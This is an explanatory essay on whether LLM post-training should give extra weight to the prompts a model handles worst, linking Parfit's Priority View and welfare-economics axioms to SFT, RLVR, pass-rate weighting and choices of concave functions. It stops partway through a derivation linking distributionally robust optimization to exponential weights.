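# Giving extra weight to the prompts a language model handles worst: prioritarian objectives in fine-tuning

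## What prioritarian weighting of prompts means

A large language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of it. Its developers then post-train it, which means training it further to be an assistant that can answer questions, follow instructions and work through problems. Post-training uses a collection of prompts, which are the requests or problems the model responds to. It normally aims for the best average result over that collection, so a gain of a given size counts the same on every prompt. Prioritarian weighting instead gives a gain more weight on a prompt the model handles badly than on one it already handles well. The name and the formula come from moral philosophy and welfare economics, where prioritarianism is the view that benefits to worse-off people carry more moral weight.

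### Three kinds of training, each with its average

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is one of the three methods into which Lambert (2025) divides post-training in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers collect prompts with good responses, and the model learns to imitate those responses. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each response, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The loss function is the same as in the original training on raw text, except that it skips the prompt's tokens, since the model has to learn to answer users rather than predict what they write. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, write the objective as a sum over examples of the log-probability of the response given the prompt, in which every example appears once, with the same coefficient.

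Preference training targets qualities that have no answer key, such as tone or helpfulness. Its data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled to show which response a judge chose. Developers can use these choices to train a reward model, which scores any response, and then train the language model to earn high scores while staying close to its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. In both versions, the objective is an average over prompts or pairs.

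Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and code. The model samples several responses to a problem. An automatic check, such as a comparison with the known answer or a set of unit tests, gives each response a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the right ones more probable. In the simplest version, the objective is the probability of a correct answer, averaged over the problems. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts from each reward the mean for that prompt's responses and divides by their standard deviation. Davis and Recht show that this division makes the objective somewhat different from the plain average.

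One model can go through supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then RLVR, as described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models. Several 2026 recipes end with distillation, in which a single final model learns from several specialist models. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

### Score, pass rate and pass@k

Weighting prompts by how well the model handles them requires a score for each prompt, where higher means better. In SFT, an obvious choice is the negative loss. In RLVR, it is the pass rate p, the probability that one sampled response is correct. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) equivalently defines the pass rate as the expected right-or-wrong reward on a prompt.

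A related quantity, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) derives it from the pass rate p. If the samples are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A dataset's pass@k is the mean over its problems. Pass@k can be much higher than the pass rate. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 has a pass@8 of about 0.57, and one with a pass rate of 0.5 has a pass@8 above 0.99.

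The true value of p cannot be observed, but with C correct responses out of N, the natural estimate is C/N. For pass@k, the unbiased estimate is the share of all k-sized subsets of the N responses that contain at least one correct response. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that zero observed successes do not imply a true probability of zero. At a pass rate of 0.1, for example, eight attempts all fail 43 per cent of the time. Any scheme that gives extra weight to low scores relies most on the scores that have the largest relative error when there are few samples.

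### Nagel's two children

The philosophical debate grew rapidly after Derek Parfit's 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?* Parfit borrows a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagines having two children, one healthy and happy and the other with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first child would flourish. The suburb would benefit the first child much more than the city would benefit the second. Parfit assigns numbers to how well off the children would be. In the city, the first child would be at 20 and the second at 10, while in the suburb they would be at 25 and 9. Each unit represents a roughly equal benefit, so a rise from 9 to 10 does a person about as much good as a rise from 99 to 100.

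A utilitarian adds up the numbers and moves to the suburb, because its total is higher (34 against 30 in Adler and Norheim's *Prioritarianism in Practice*). Parfit's alternative, the Priority View, is that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." To calculate this, one applies a function g to each number before adding. The function must be strictly increasing, so that being better off always counts as better, and strictly concave, so that each further unit adds less than the one before.

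| Move | First child | Second child | Plain sum | Sum of logarithms | Sum of −1/w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 | 5.30 | −0.1500 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 | 5.42 | −0.1511 |

With g(w) = −1/w, the choice flips narrowly to the city. The second child's single unit is worth 1/9 − 1/10, about 0.0111, and the first child's five units are worth 1/20 − 1/25, which is 0.0100. The logarithm is also concave, but it still favours the suburb. So the Priority View settles Nagel's case only once we decide how strong the priority is, which Parfit leaves to judgement.

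Two features of Parfit's view carry over to training. The first is that benefits to the worst off matter more, even when those people are harder to help and gain less. Utilitarians also often help the worst off first, because those people are often the easiest to help. Similarly, an average objective puts effort into hard prompts when progress on them is quick, but this does not make it prioritarian. The second feature is that priority depends on absolute levels. In Parfit's analogy, people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 therefore has the same weight whether the other prompts are at 0.2 or 0.9. There is also no merit in lowering the pass rates of the good prompts to match it, which is how Parfit's view avoids the "levelling down" objection to egalitarianism.

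### The formula

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines the view by the sum that the table used. Put prompts in the place of people and scores in the place of well-being, and the prioritarian objective for n prompts with scores s₁ to sₙ is

g(s₁) + g(s₂) + … + g(sₙ),

with g strictly increasing and strictly concave. The average objective is the same expression with g(s) = s. (Dividing by n changes nothing, since n is fixed.)

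The priority weight of a prompt is g′(s), the slope of g at the prompt's current score s. A small gain Δs on that prompt raises the objective by about g′(s) × Δs, and because g is concave, the weight is largest for the lowest-scoring prompts. By the chain rule, the gradient of the objective is the sum of the gradients of the individual scores, each multiplied by its priority weight. Implementing a prioritarian objective can therefore require only one extra factor per prompt, recomputed as the scores change. Doubling g doubles every weight but doesn't change the ranking of outcomes, so priority depends only on the ratios between weights.

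Whether an objective is prioritarian depends on the scale of the score. Parfit needed his units to be equal benefits before he could ask whether some of them mattered more, and the same is true for prompts. Pass rates meet this requirement fairly well, since a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 and a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 both mean five more correct responses in every hundred. It is less clear that equal increases in log-probability are equal benefits. The SFT objective is a plain average if the score is the log-probability of the reference response, but it is already a prioritarian sum, with a logarithmic g, if the score is the probability itself.

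### Three conditions that single out the formula

Other methods also favour low scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes them by three axioms and illustrates each with lists of four numbers, which can stand here for the scores of four prompts.

Under the Pigou-Dalton axiom, moving some amount from a better-off position to a worse-off one is an improvement if it shrinks the gap between them and changes nothing else. The list (7, 5, 25, 5) must therefore rank above (10, 2, 25, 5). Both lists sum to 42, so a utilitarian is indifferent between them, which violates the axiom. Any strictly concave g satisfies it.

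Separability requires that the ranking of two lists of scores not depend on entries that are the same in both. If a rule ranks (5, 5, 5, 5) above (10, 3, 5, 5), then changing the last two entries to 80 and 30 in both lists must not alter the order, so (5, 5, 80, 30) must rank above (10, 3, 80, 30). A generalised Gini rule violates this condition. It sorts the scores and gives the lowest the largest fixed weight, the next lowest a smaller one, and so on. With weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, the weighted totals are 50 and 47 for the first pair of lists, but 175 and 182 for the second. The ranking reverses because the 10 has moved from the highest score in its list to the second lowest.

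The leximin rule violates continuity, which requires a strict preference to survive sufficiently small changes in the numbers. Leximin compares the worst entries of two lists, then, if those tie, the second-worst, and so on. It ranks (1, 9, 12, 15) above (1, 7, 50, 100) because the worst entries tie and 9 is greater than 7. But subtracting any positive amount, however small, from each number in the first list reverses the ranking, because its worst entry is then below 1.

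The sufficientist rule in the table gives any gain below a threshold, however small, priority over any gain above it, which violates continuity. Above the threshold the rule adds up gains, so transfers there don't change its ranking, and it also fails Pigou-Dalton.

| Rule | Pigou-Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prioritarian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
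| Generalised Gini | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sufficientist | No | Yes | No |

Only the prioritarian row has three yeses. Any ranking, listed here or not, that satisfies all three axioms must be prioritarian, provided it depends only on the numbers, places an outcome higher when someone gains and no one loses, and ignores who holds which position.

For training, separability and continuity are mostly matters of convenience. Separability lets a developer compute a prompt's weight from its own score, without ranking the rest of the dataset. Continuity protects the objective against noise. Under leximin, which lacks it, one lucky sample on the worst prompt could reverse a comparison. The condition about ignoring who holds which position fits prompts less well. It implies that swapping the pass rates of a question about drug doses and a request for a limerick would make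 no difference. Few developers would accept this. They can multiply in a separate weight for importance, but that weight doesn't depend on how badly the model is doing.

### Three prompts and one training step

Suppose a training set holds three prompts with pass rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The next training step can either add 0.05 to the first prompt's pass rate or add 0.08 to the third's.

| Outcome | First | Second | Third | Sum | Sum of logarithms |
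|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.50 | −3.10 |
| Step on the first prompt | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.55 | −2.70 |
| Step on the third prompt | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.58 | −3.02 |

The average objective rises more if the third prompt improves, since 0.08 is more than 0.05. With a logarithmic g, improving the first prompt gives the larger gain, 0.41 against 0.09. The slope of the logarithm at s is 1/s, so the priority weights are 10 for the first prompt and about 1.1 for the third, a ratio of nine to one. A rise of just 0.009 on the first prompt would therefore match the 0.08 on the third. In Nagel's example, the same function ranked the suburb higher because the larger benefit was five times the smaller, while the children's levels differed by a factor of only about two.

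### When the weights make a difference

If both improvements were available at once, the choice of g would not matter, because every strictly increasing g ranks (0.15, 0.50, 0.98) above either single improvement. Davis and Recht write the RLVR objective as the average of h(p) over prompts, for some increasing function h. They observe that a model expressive enough to answer every prompt correctly maximises this average at the same point for every h, with all pass rates at 1. The choice of h then makes no difference, and they see no reason to prefer any h to the identity, which gives the average objective.

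Most training runs stop well short of the limit, though. Davis and Recht allow that h may affect the path of optimisation, and a run that ends with some pass rates below 1 has stopped partway along that path. Which prompts are still below 1 at that point depends on what they were competing for.

Giving some prompts extra weight can make a model worse at others, because all prompts share the model's parameters and an update that helps one can hurt another. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines this in training that maximises pass@k, which gives more weight to prompts with low pass rates. Pass@1, the ordinary pass rate, can fall as a result, and the paper traces the fall to cases where the extra weight goes to prompts whose improvement harms others.

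Under an average objective, including a prompt twice in the training set doubles its weight, so the make-up of a dataset already weights the prompts, whether or not anyone intended it.

Compute is the third scarce resource. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) gives the total budget for reinforcement learning with standard GRPO as K × M × N responses, with N responses drawn for each of M prompts in each of K passes through the data. Under a fixed budget, more responses for one prompt mean fewer for the rest. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives an example with an easier and a harder question. When each gets eight responses, none of the responses to the harder question are correct, so all its rewards are zero and it provides no training signal. Drawing four responses for the easier question and twelve for the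 harder one keeps the total at sixteen and may produce a usable signal from both.

The first two prompts of the running example show the effect of such a shift. With eight responses each, the prompt at 0.1 produces a useless group, all wrong or all right, 43 per cent of the time, and the prompt at 0.5 does so less than 1 per cent of the time. If the first prompt gets twelve responses and the second gets four, the figures are 28 and 12.5 per cent. This is a reason to collect more informative samples, but not by itself a reason to favour the prompts the model handles worst. The prompt at 0.9 produces a useless group just as often as the prompt at 0.1, because its eight responses so often all succeed, and by the same reasoning it too should get more of them. Common practice is to drop both prompts instead. According to Lambert, many developers restrict RLVR to problems that the starting model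 solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. In the running example, that would leave only the middle prompt and give the one the model handles worst a weight of zero.

A developer who trains a model weights the prompts in some way, knowingly or not. Should a gain on the prompts that the model handles worst count for more than an equal gain elsewhere? If so, how much more should it count, at which stage of training, and how much worse may the model become on the prompts it already handles well?

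## Deciding whether a low-scoring prompt has a claim to priority

The moral case for priority is about people. Nagel's second child has a claim to extra weight because his life goes badly, but a prompt has no life. Any moral claim a low-scoring prompt has on training must come from the person who sent it, and the difficulty of a request is poor evidence of how well off its sender is.

Suppose a comfortable student sends an olympiad problem that the model solves one time in ten, and a frightened tenant asks what an eviction notice means, which the model gets right nine times in ten. Suppose also that the student's well-being is 81 and the tenant's is 16, that a right answer is worth 4 units to either, and that g is the square root. A right answer then adds √85 − √81, about 0.22, for the student and √20 − √16, about 0.47, for the tenant. A prioritarian who knew these facts would give the tenant's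 prompt more than twice the weight of the student's, even though the model answers the tenant's correctly more often.

How badly off a person is depends on the period considered. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) distinguishes prioritarians who look at a person's whole life from those who look at how the person is doing when the benefit arrives. The tenant's bad month matters a great deal on the second view, but rather little on the first if the rest of the tenant's life goes well. The difficulty of the request doesn't matter on either view.

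### What a score would have to measure

A sum of g(score) has moral significance only if the score is a proxy for well-being. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the numbers must allow comparisons of both levels and differences, within one person and between people. Suppose a user's well-being is b after a wrong response and b + s after a right one, so s is the stake.

Levels are comparable if people whose prompts score lower are worse off. That holds if b is the same for everyone, or if it is lower for people who send hard prompts. Differences are comparable if a rise of 0.05 in the pass rate is the same benefit on every prompt, which requires equal stakes. Where stakes differ, the developer has to know them, because a rise of 0.05 with a stake of 20 is worth as much as a rise of 0.5 with a stake of 2. The developer can sometimes infer the stake from the text of a prompt,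 as with the eviction notice, but can seldom infer b.

These comparisons don't have to be exact. In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) doubts that there are, even in principle, precise differences in how well off people are. He meant the figures for Nagel's children to show only that the choice matters much more to the first child and that the second is much worse off either way. A developer could likewise sort prompts into coarse categories. But even a coarse ranking has to put prompts in the right order, and ranking by pass rate put the student and the tenant in the wrong order.

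The developer also has to settle on a scale before choosing g. The philosopher John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism is a distinct view, since anyone can relabel g(well-being) as "well-being" and call the same sum utilitarian. The reply given in the encyclopedia is that a measure of well-being must be plausible independently of the moral ranking it produces.

### Chances and outcomes

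Even with equal users and equal stakes, prioritarians disagree about whether g should apply to the pass rate, which is the chance of a right answer, or to the answer the user gets, which is either right or wrong.

Ex ante prioritarianism applies g to each person's expected well-being and adds up the results. Ex post prioritarianism applies g to each person's final well-being, adds up the results for each possible outcome, and takes the expected value of those sums. In the encyclopedia's example, a coin toss will leave one of two people, Carlie and Dave, at 80 and the other at 20, or both can have 50 for certain. Each person's expected well-being is 50 either way, so ex ante prioritarianism ranks the options equally. With the square root as g, the ex post value is √80 + √20, about 13.4, for the gamble and 2 × √50, about 14.1, for the certain option.

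If the certain option is lowered to 49 each, its ex post score is 14, which still beats the gamble, although both Carlie and Dave would expect more from the gamble. This violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that an option is better if it gives every person higher expected well-being. Utilitarians consider this a powerful objection to the ex post view. The ex ante view satisfies the principle but has a different defect. It ranks the gamble higher before the toss, even though it ranks 49 each as the better outcome however the coin lands. Any ranking that favours transfers from better-off to worse-off people, not just one that uses the square root, must have one of these two defects.

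Parfit would give up ex ante Pareto, the principle that an act is better if it gives everyone better prospects. In one of his cases, either Tom is at 10 and Ted at 80, or the reverse, with equal probability. We can raise the worse-off man to 20 or the better-off man to 91. Raising the better-off man gives each of them an expected level of 50.5, compared with 50 if we raise the worse-off man. But we know it will be worse for whichever man is at 10, and Parfit thinks it doesn't matter that we don't know which of them that is.

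Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, also argue against ex ante Pareto, starting from a US task force's 2009 decision on mammograms. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey describes a climate change that is sure to do harm, though each person may gain or lose depending on the scenario. If nobody's expected utility falls, an ex ante egalitarian would judge the change harmless while knowing that it will turn out to be catastrophic.

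Another reply is that expected well-being may be the wrong measure of a person's prospects. If the risk of losing ten units is worse for someone than an equal chance of gaining ten is good, the value of a prospect is the expectation of some concave function of well-being. If that function is g, the ex post view satisfies ex ante Pareto after all. One could instead build attitudes to risk into the measure of well-being, as von Neumann–Morgenstern utility does by fitting its numbers to preferences between gambles. But *Antiprioritarianism* (Greaves, 2015) argues that the intuition of priority to the worse off gives no support to a concave function of well-being measured this way.

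Toby Ord raised a more awkward case for the ex post view. Alexandrie (2023), in *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*, illustrates it by scoring each option by the expected sum of the square roots of people's levels. A gamble leaves two people both at 4 or both at 100, with equal probability, and the alternative leaves one at 36 and the other at 49 for certain. The gamble scores 12 and the alternative 13, so on this view the alternative is better, even though it is worse for both people in expectation and less equal. Alexandrie points to a third rule that avoids this by replacing each outcome with the level that would be just as good if everyone had it, then taking the expected value of those levels. Under that rule, the gamble scores 52 and the alternative 42.25.

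### Why right-or-wrong answers give a straight line

For a response that is simply right or wrong, the choice between the ex ante and ex post views decides whether hard prompts get any extra weight. Score a wrong response 0 and a right one 1. With pass rate p, the ex post value of a prompt is

(1 − p) × g(0) + p × g(1) = g(0) + p × (g(1) − g(0)).

This is linear in p, with the same slope, g(1) − g(0), for every prompt, so its sum over prompts is a constant plus a fixed multiple of the summed pass rates. The ex post objective therefore ranks models exactly as the average objective does. The shape of g between 0 and 1 has no effect, because every response scores either 0 or 1.

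The result is less odd than it looks, because someone who gains when an easy prompt's pass rate rises would otherwise have received a wrong answer, just like someone who gains on a hard prompt. The model's usual success on the easy prompt would not have made that wrong answer any better for them.

The earlier example of three prompts used an ex ante objective, because it applied g, the logarithm, to pass rates. An ex post objective can't use the logarithm here, since the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, but both objectives can use the square root. With the square root, adding 0.05 to the pass rate of the prompt at 0.1 raises the ex ante sum by 0.071, while adding 0.08 to that of the prompt at 0.9 raises it by 0.041. The ex post sum rises by 0.05 and 0.08 respectively, the same as the plain sum.

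The line can stay straight while its slope reflects differences between users. For a user at level b with stake s, the slope is g(b + s) − g(b), which gives 0.22 for the student and 0.47 for the tenant. Concern for final outcomes can therefore justify extra weight on prompts from people who are worse off or have more at stake, but that weight does not change with how well the model handles the prompt.

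Economists study the same structure in risks to life, where the two outcomes are survival and death. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013) compare ex ante and ex post prioritarian ways of valuing a lower risk of death. They examine when each is sensitive to the risk a person already faces, which corresponds here to a prompt's failure rate. *Evaluating life or death prospects* finds that there are more ways to respect ex ante and ex post aims together when outcomes are binary than in general. The straight line is a simple example. Its sum rises whenever every pass rate does, so it does not conflict with ex ante Pareto.

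The rule that rescued Ord's gamble hardly changes the conclusion. If responses succeed or fail independently and g is the square root, the rule maximises the expected square of the share of right answers. With three prompts at pass rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, it gives the prompt at 0.1 about 1.7 times the weight of the prompt at 0.9. But with 10,000 prompts and the same average pass rate, the weights at 0.1 and 0.9 differ by less than 0.02 per cent.

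### Weighting responses or weighting chances

In code, the two views differ in the order of two operations. Suppose one of eight responses to a prompt is correct. Taking the square root of each reward and then averaging gives 0.125, the same as the plain average. Averaging first and then taking the root gives 0.354. Only the second calculation depends on the curve of g and produces a priority weight that changes with the pass rate.

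A developer who applies a concave function to right-or-wrong rewards, hoping to favour hard prompts, therefore only shifts and rescales the rewards. GRPO removes even the rescaling, because it standardises each prompt's rewards.

When responses can earn partial credit, it matters whether the objective transforms each prompt's average reward or the reward of each response. Suppose one prompt always earns 0.5, and another earns 0 or 1 with equal probability. An ex ante objective gives them the same value because their average rewards are equal. Taking the square root of each response's reward before averaging gives 0.71 for the first prompt and 0.5 for the second. This favours steadiness within a prompt, which may be worth having but is a different aim from helping the prompts with the lowest averages. The comparison also assumes that a reward of 0.5 means the same on both prompts, which learned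 reward models don't guarantee.

### When a low chance matters in itself

To justify an ex ante objective, we need a reason to value the chance of a correct answer for its own sake. Parfit offers one in a case where Jack and Jill will both die at 40 unless cured, and we can cure only one, who will then live to 80. The outcome is equally good whichever of them we save, but Parfit thinks we should toss a coin, which gives each of them a life expectancy of 60. He revises the Priority View accordingly, so that we have stronger reasons to give people benefits, or expected benefits, the worse off they are or can expect to be.

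If two users each send one request, pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 yield one right answer on average, as do 0.5 and 0.5, but the second pair is better on the revised view. It is harder to say how many right answers would be worth giving up for more equal chances. One of Parfit's principles applies only when the expected outcomes are equally good and the total expected benefit is the same, so it could not justify choosing a gain of 0.05 over one of 0.08. His broader principle could, but he leaves open how much weight chances should have relative to outcomes. The analogy is also strained, because the coin toss decides half of Jill's life, whereas a single request is usually a small part of anyone's prospects. A user with a 0.1 chance of a right answer may also be doing very well overall.

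There is a better reason for priority when one person sends many prompts of the same kind. A user who sends a hundred requests at a pass rate of 0.1 gets about ten right answers. That share is an outcome the user experiences, so the ex post view can apply g to it. The table shows the resulting priority weights when g is the square root, each user sends only one kind of prompt, and responses succeed or fail independently.

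| Similar prompts per user | Weight at p = 0.1 | Weight at p = 0.9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.95 | 0.54 | 3.6 |
| Very many | 1.58 | 0.53 | 3.0 |

A good deal of priority returns with only two prompts per user. The ratio at ten prompts is above its final value because the square root is steepest near zero, and a user with ten hard prompts has a 35 per cent chance of getting no right answers. The table is a good fit for someone who writes only in a language the model handles badly. A dataset of unrelated olympiad problems, each from a different sender, belongs in its first row.

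### Trade-offs within one life

The table assumes that different people send the hard prompts and the easy ones. When the same people send both, the argument faces an objection that Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) raised against the Priority View in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*.

*Equality versus Priority* (2018), a later chapter by Otsuka and Voorhoeve, illustrates their objection with a variant of Nagel's case. Cathy is an only child with an even chance of developing a disability. In the city, her well-being would be 60 if she is healthy and 39 if she is disabled. In the suburb, it would be 70 or 30. Her expected well-being is 49.5 in the city and 50 in the suburb, so a parent thinking only of Cathy would choose the suburb. The ex post view can require choosing the city, for the same reason that it would with two children, one healthy and one disabled. Otsuka and Voorhoeve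 object that the view can require acting against the expected interests of the only person affected, and that it treats a trade-off between two possible futures of one person like a conflict between two people. If Cathy becomes disabled, her parent can still tell her that the suburb was the better bet for her, but this justification isn't available for a disabled child whose healthy sibling got the benefit, because that child never stood to gain from the choice.

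*In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter 2012) replies that the objection rests on an intuition that prioritarians need not share. Many people would think it right to guard Cathy against the worse future simply because it is worse. Porter also argues that the Priority View takes the separateness of persons seriously, because it does not let just any slightly larger gain to someone well off outweigh a small loss to someone badly off. The objection must therefore be that the view neglects the unity of one person's life. He grants that a parent could offer Cathy the justification, but denies that this settles what justice requires. If Emma deserves ten years in prison for a killing, a gamble between fifteen years and immediate release would also offer her a prospect of gain, but someone who believes in deserved punishment would not feel bound to offer it.

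Parfit disputes the contrast between the two kinds of case. Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree that we should help whichever of Tom and Ted is badly off, even though the other act has a higher expected benefit for each of them. Without Ted, Tom's prospects and possible complaints would be the same, so it is hard to see why the right act should change. Parfit also holds that if a conscious patient prefers the treatment with the higher expected benefit, we ought to respect that preference, even if we would choose more cautiously for someone who can't be asked.

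He accepts that a risk can weigh more when one person bears the possible loss and another gets the possible gain, and he explains this by each person's prospects. Suppose Jack can live to 70 for certain, or take an even chance of living to 60 or 90. The gamble raises his life expectancy to 75. If Jack instead bears the risk of dying at 60 while Jill gets the chance of living to 90, his life expectancy falls to 65 and hers rises to 80. A view that gives weight to poor prospects can accept the first gamble and reject the second.

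Much of this dispute does not matter for a user who sends both hard and easy prompts. Suppose a user sends a hundred prompts with a pass rate of 0.1 and a hundred with a pass rate of 0.9, all with the same stake, and so gets about 100 right answers. Raising the pass rate on the hard prompts by 0.05 would bring that to about 105, and raising it on the easy ones by 0.08 would bring it to about 108. Cathy will have only one of her two futures, but this user sends both kinds of prompt, so gains on one kind actually make up for failures on the other. Porter and Parfit defend caution about how badly a person may end up, and this user ends up with about 105 or 108 right answers. An objective that applies g to each prompt separately scores the first option higher, but none of the replies on behalf of the Priority View supports choosing it. Someone who gives priority to bad moments rather than bad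 lives could still favor improving the hard prompts, if those come at the user's worst moments.

The dispute does matter for a user who will need only one kind of help and doesn't yet know which. If both kinds are equally likely, the expected share of right answers is 0.525 after the step on the hard prompts and 0.54 after the step on the easy ones. The square root still favours the hard prompts. Otsuka and Voorhoeve would object to this, but Porter would not. I see no decisive argument on either side, but a developer can often ask users which model they would rather have, and Parfit's point about the conscious patient gives their answer considerable weight.

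### Reasons that don't depend on fairness

Developers may have good reasons to give low-scoring prompts extra weight without believing that anyone has a claim to it. These reasons are instrumental, meaning that the weights are a way to get a better result by some other measure. Each reason supports a different pattern of weights.

Future usage may differ from the training set. In the three-prompt example, the step on the hard prompt is the better choice if that prompt will receive more than 1.6 times as many future requests as the easy one. Not knowing how usage will change is a reason to favour the hard prompt only if the developer wants protection against the least favourable mix of requests, which is the aim of distributionally robust optimization. Without that aim, the uncertainty favours neither prompt, since usage could just as easily shift toward the easy one.

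Returns also diminish on nearly solved prompts, but the average objective already accounts for the fact that a pass rate of 0.98 can rise by only 0.02. The case for extra weight is stronger when additional right answers are worth less as the pass rate rises. For example, if a user can recognise a right answer and try eight times, raising the pass rate from 0.10 to 0.15 increases the chance of getting one by 16 percentage points, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.98 adds practically nothing. The reverse is true if the user needs ten right answers in a row. Raising the pass rate from 0.90 to 0.98 then increases the chance of success from 35 to 82 per cent, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 leaves that chance near zero.

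When some failures are severe, a prompt's weight should depend on the harm its failures cause, so even a prompt with a pass rate of 0.95 may get the most weight.

Finally, the model learns faster from some prompts than from others. The variance of a right-or-wrong reward is p × (1 − p), where p is the pass rate. This is 0.25 at a pass rate of 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9. A developer who wants varied rewards should therefore give more weight to prompts with pass rates near 0.5, and should remove the extra weight once it stops speeding up training.

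A developer who gives low-scoring prompts extra weight for instrumental reasons should stop if the model gets worse by the measure the weighting was meant to improve. But one who does it for moral reasons may permanently accept fewer right answers overall because they care who gets them.

### Questions for choosing a reason

1. Would the developer keep the extra weight if it lowered the total number of right answers for good? If not, the reason is instrumental, and the developer should name the expected benefit and test for it.
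2. Does the developer know who sends these prompts, or what a wrong answer costs them? If so, weight by the sender's position and the stake, whatever the pass rate.
3. Does each user send one such prompt or many? With one, concern for outcomes supports the average objective. With many, g can apply to each user's share of right answers.
4. Do the same users send the prompts that would lose out? If so, add up each user's gains and losses before applying g.
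5. Does a fair chance of a right answer matter even to someone who asks once? Only a developer who thinks so has a moral reason to apply g to the pass rate of a single prompt, and that developer should decide in advance how many right answers the fairer chances are worth.

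## Choosing how steeply to favour the worst prompts

A developer who decides to favour low-scoring prompts must next choose g. Its shape determines how many right answers on well-handled prompts the developer would give up for one more on a badly handled prompt. Two families of functions cover most uses, each with a single number that sets its steepness. Two other rules, conditional value at risk (CVaR) and the pure worst case, weight prompts by rank instead of score.

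### Power functions

The economist Anthony Atkinson's family, from 1970, is

g(s) = s^(1 − ε) / (1 − ε),

with the logarithm taking over at ε = 1. The slope is s^(−ε), so a prompt with pass rate p has a priority weight of p^(−ε). At ε = 0 this is the average objective. The square root, the logarithm and −1/w, all used above, correspond to ε = 0.5, 1 and 2. Nagel's family should move to the city only if ε is above about 1.88.

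| ε | Weight at 0.1 | Weight at 0.5 | Weight at 0.9 | Equivalent equal pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 100 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.23 |

The last column gives what economists call the equally-distributed equivalent, which is the inverse of g applied to the average of g over the prompts, as in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024). At ε = 1, a model with a pass rate of 0.36 on all three prompts is as good as one with pass rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, although it gives 29 per cent fewer right answers. As ε grows, the equivalent falls towards 0.1, the lowest pass rate.

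With a power function, any positive ε gives infinite weight to a prompt whose estimated pass rate is 0, which happens when none of eight responses is correct. Adding a small constant to every pass rate avoids this but also makes the weighting less steep. With 0.05 added and ε = 1, a prompt at zero has a weight of 20, and the ratio between the weights of the prompts at 0.1 and 0.9 drops from 9 to 6.3.

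Papers also use different parameters for this family. Cousins (2024), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, uses the exponent, 1 − ε, so 1 means no priority. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) does the same when it combines the rewards of several groups of people, and an exponent of minus infinity counts only the worst-off group. A setting of 1 therefore means the plain average in these two papers but the logarithm in papers that use ε.

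### Exponential weights

The second family, which economists call Kolm-Pollak, is

g(s) = −exp(−s/τ),

where τ is a positive number called the temperature. The priority weight is proportional to exp(−s/τ), and a lower temperature makes it steeper. Relative to the prompt at 0.9, the prompts at 0.1 and 0.5 have weights of 2.2 and 1.5 at τ = 1, 5.0 and 2.2 at τ = 0.5, and 55 and 7.4 at τ = 0.2. *A scalable optimization approach for equitable facility location* (2024) uses this family to choose sites for public facilities. One parameter moves its objective from residents' average distance to the longest distance anyone has to travel.

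Multiplying every score by ten makes exponential weights much steeper, unless τ also rises tenfold, but leaves Atkinson's weight ratios unchanged. Adding a constant to every score changes Atkinson's ratios but not the exponential ones, so the exponential family is the natural choice for scores with no meaningful zero, such as the output of a learned reward model. It also accepts negative scores, such as log-probabilities, which power functions generally do not. For pass rates, which run from 0 to 1, the largest exponential weight is at most exp(1/τ) times the smallest, or about 148 times at τ = 0.2.

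### From the least favourable mix to exponential weights

Exponential weights also arise from distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains a model for the worst mix of prompts in a given set of mixes. Let each prompt's loss be ℓᵢ = 1 − sᵢ, and let a mix be a list of non-negative shares q₁ to qₙ that add up to 1. The training set is the even mix, with a share of 1/n for each prompt.

1. Imagine an adversary who picks the mix with the highest average loss but pays a penalty for moving away from the even mix. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ qᵢ log(n qᵢ), measures that distance. It is zero for the even mix and log n when one prompt has the whole share. The adversary maximises Σ qᵢℓᵢ − τ Σ qᵢ log(n qᵢ).

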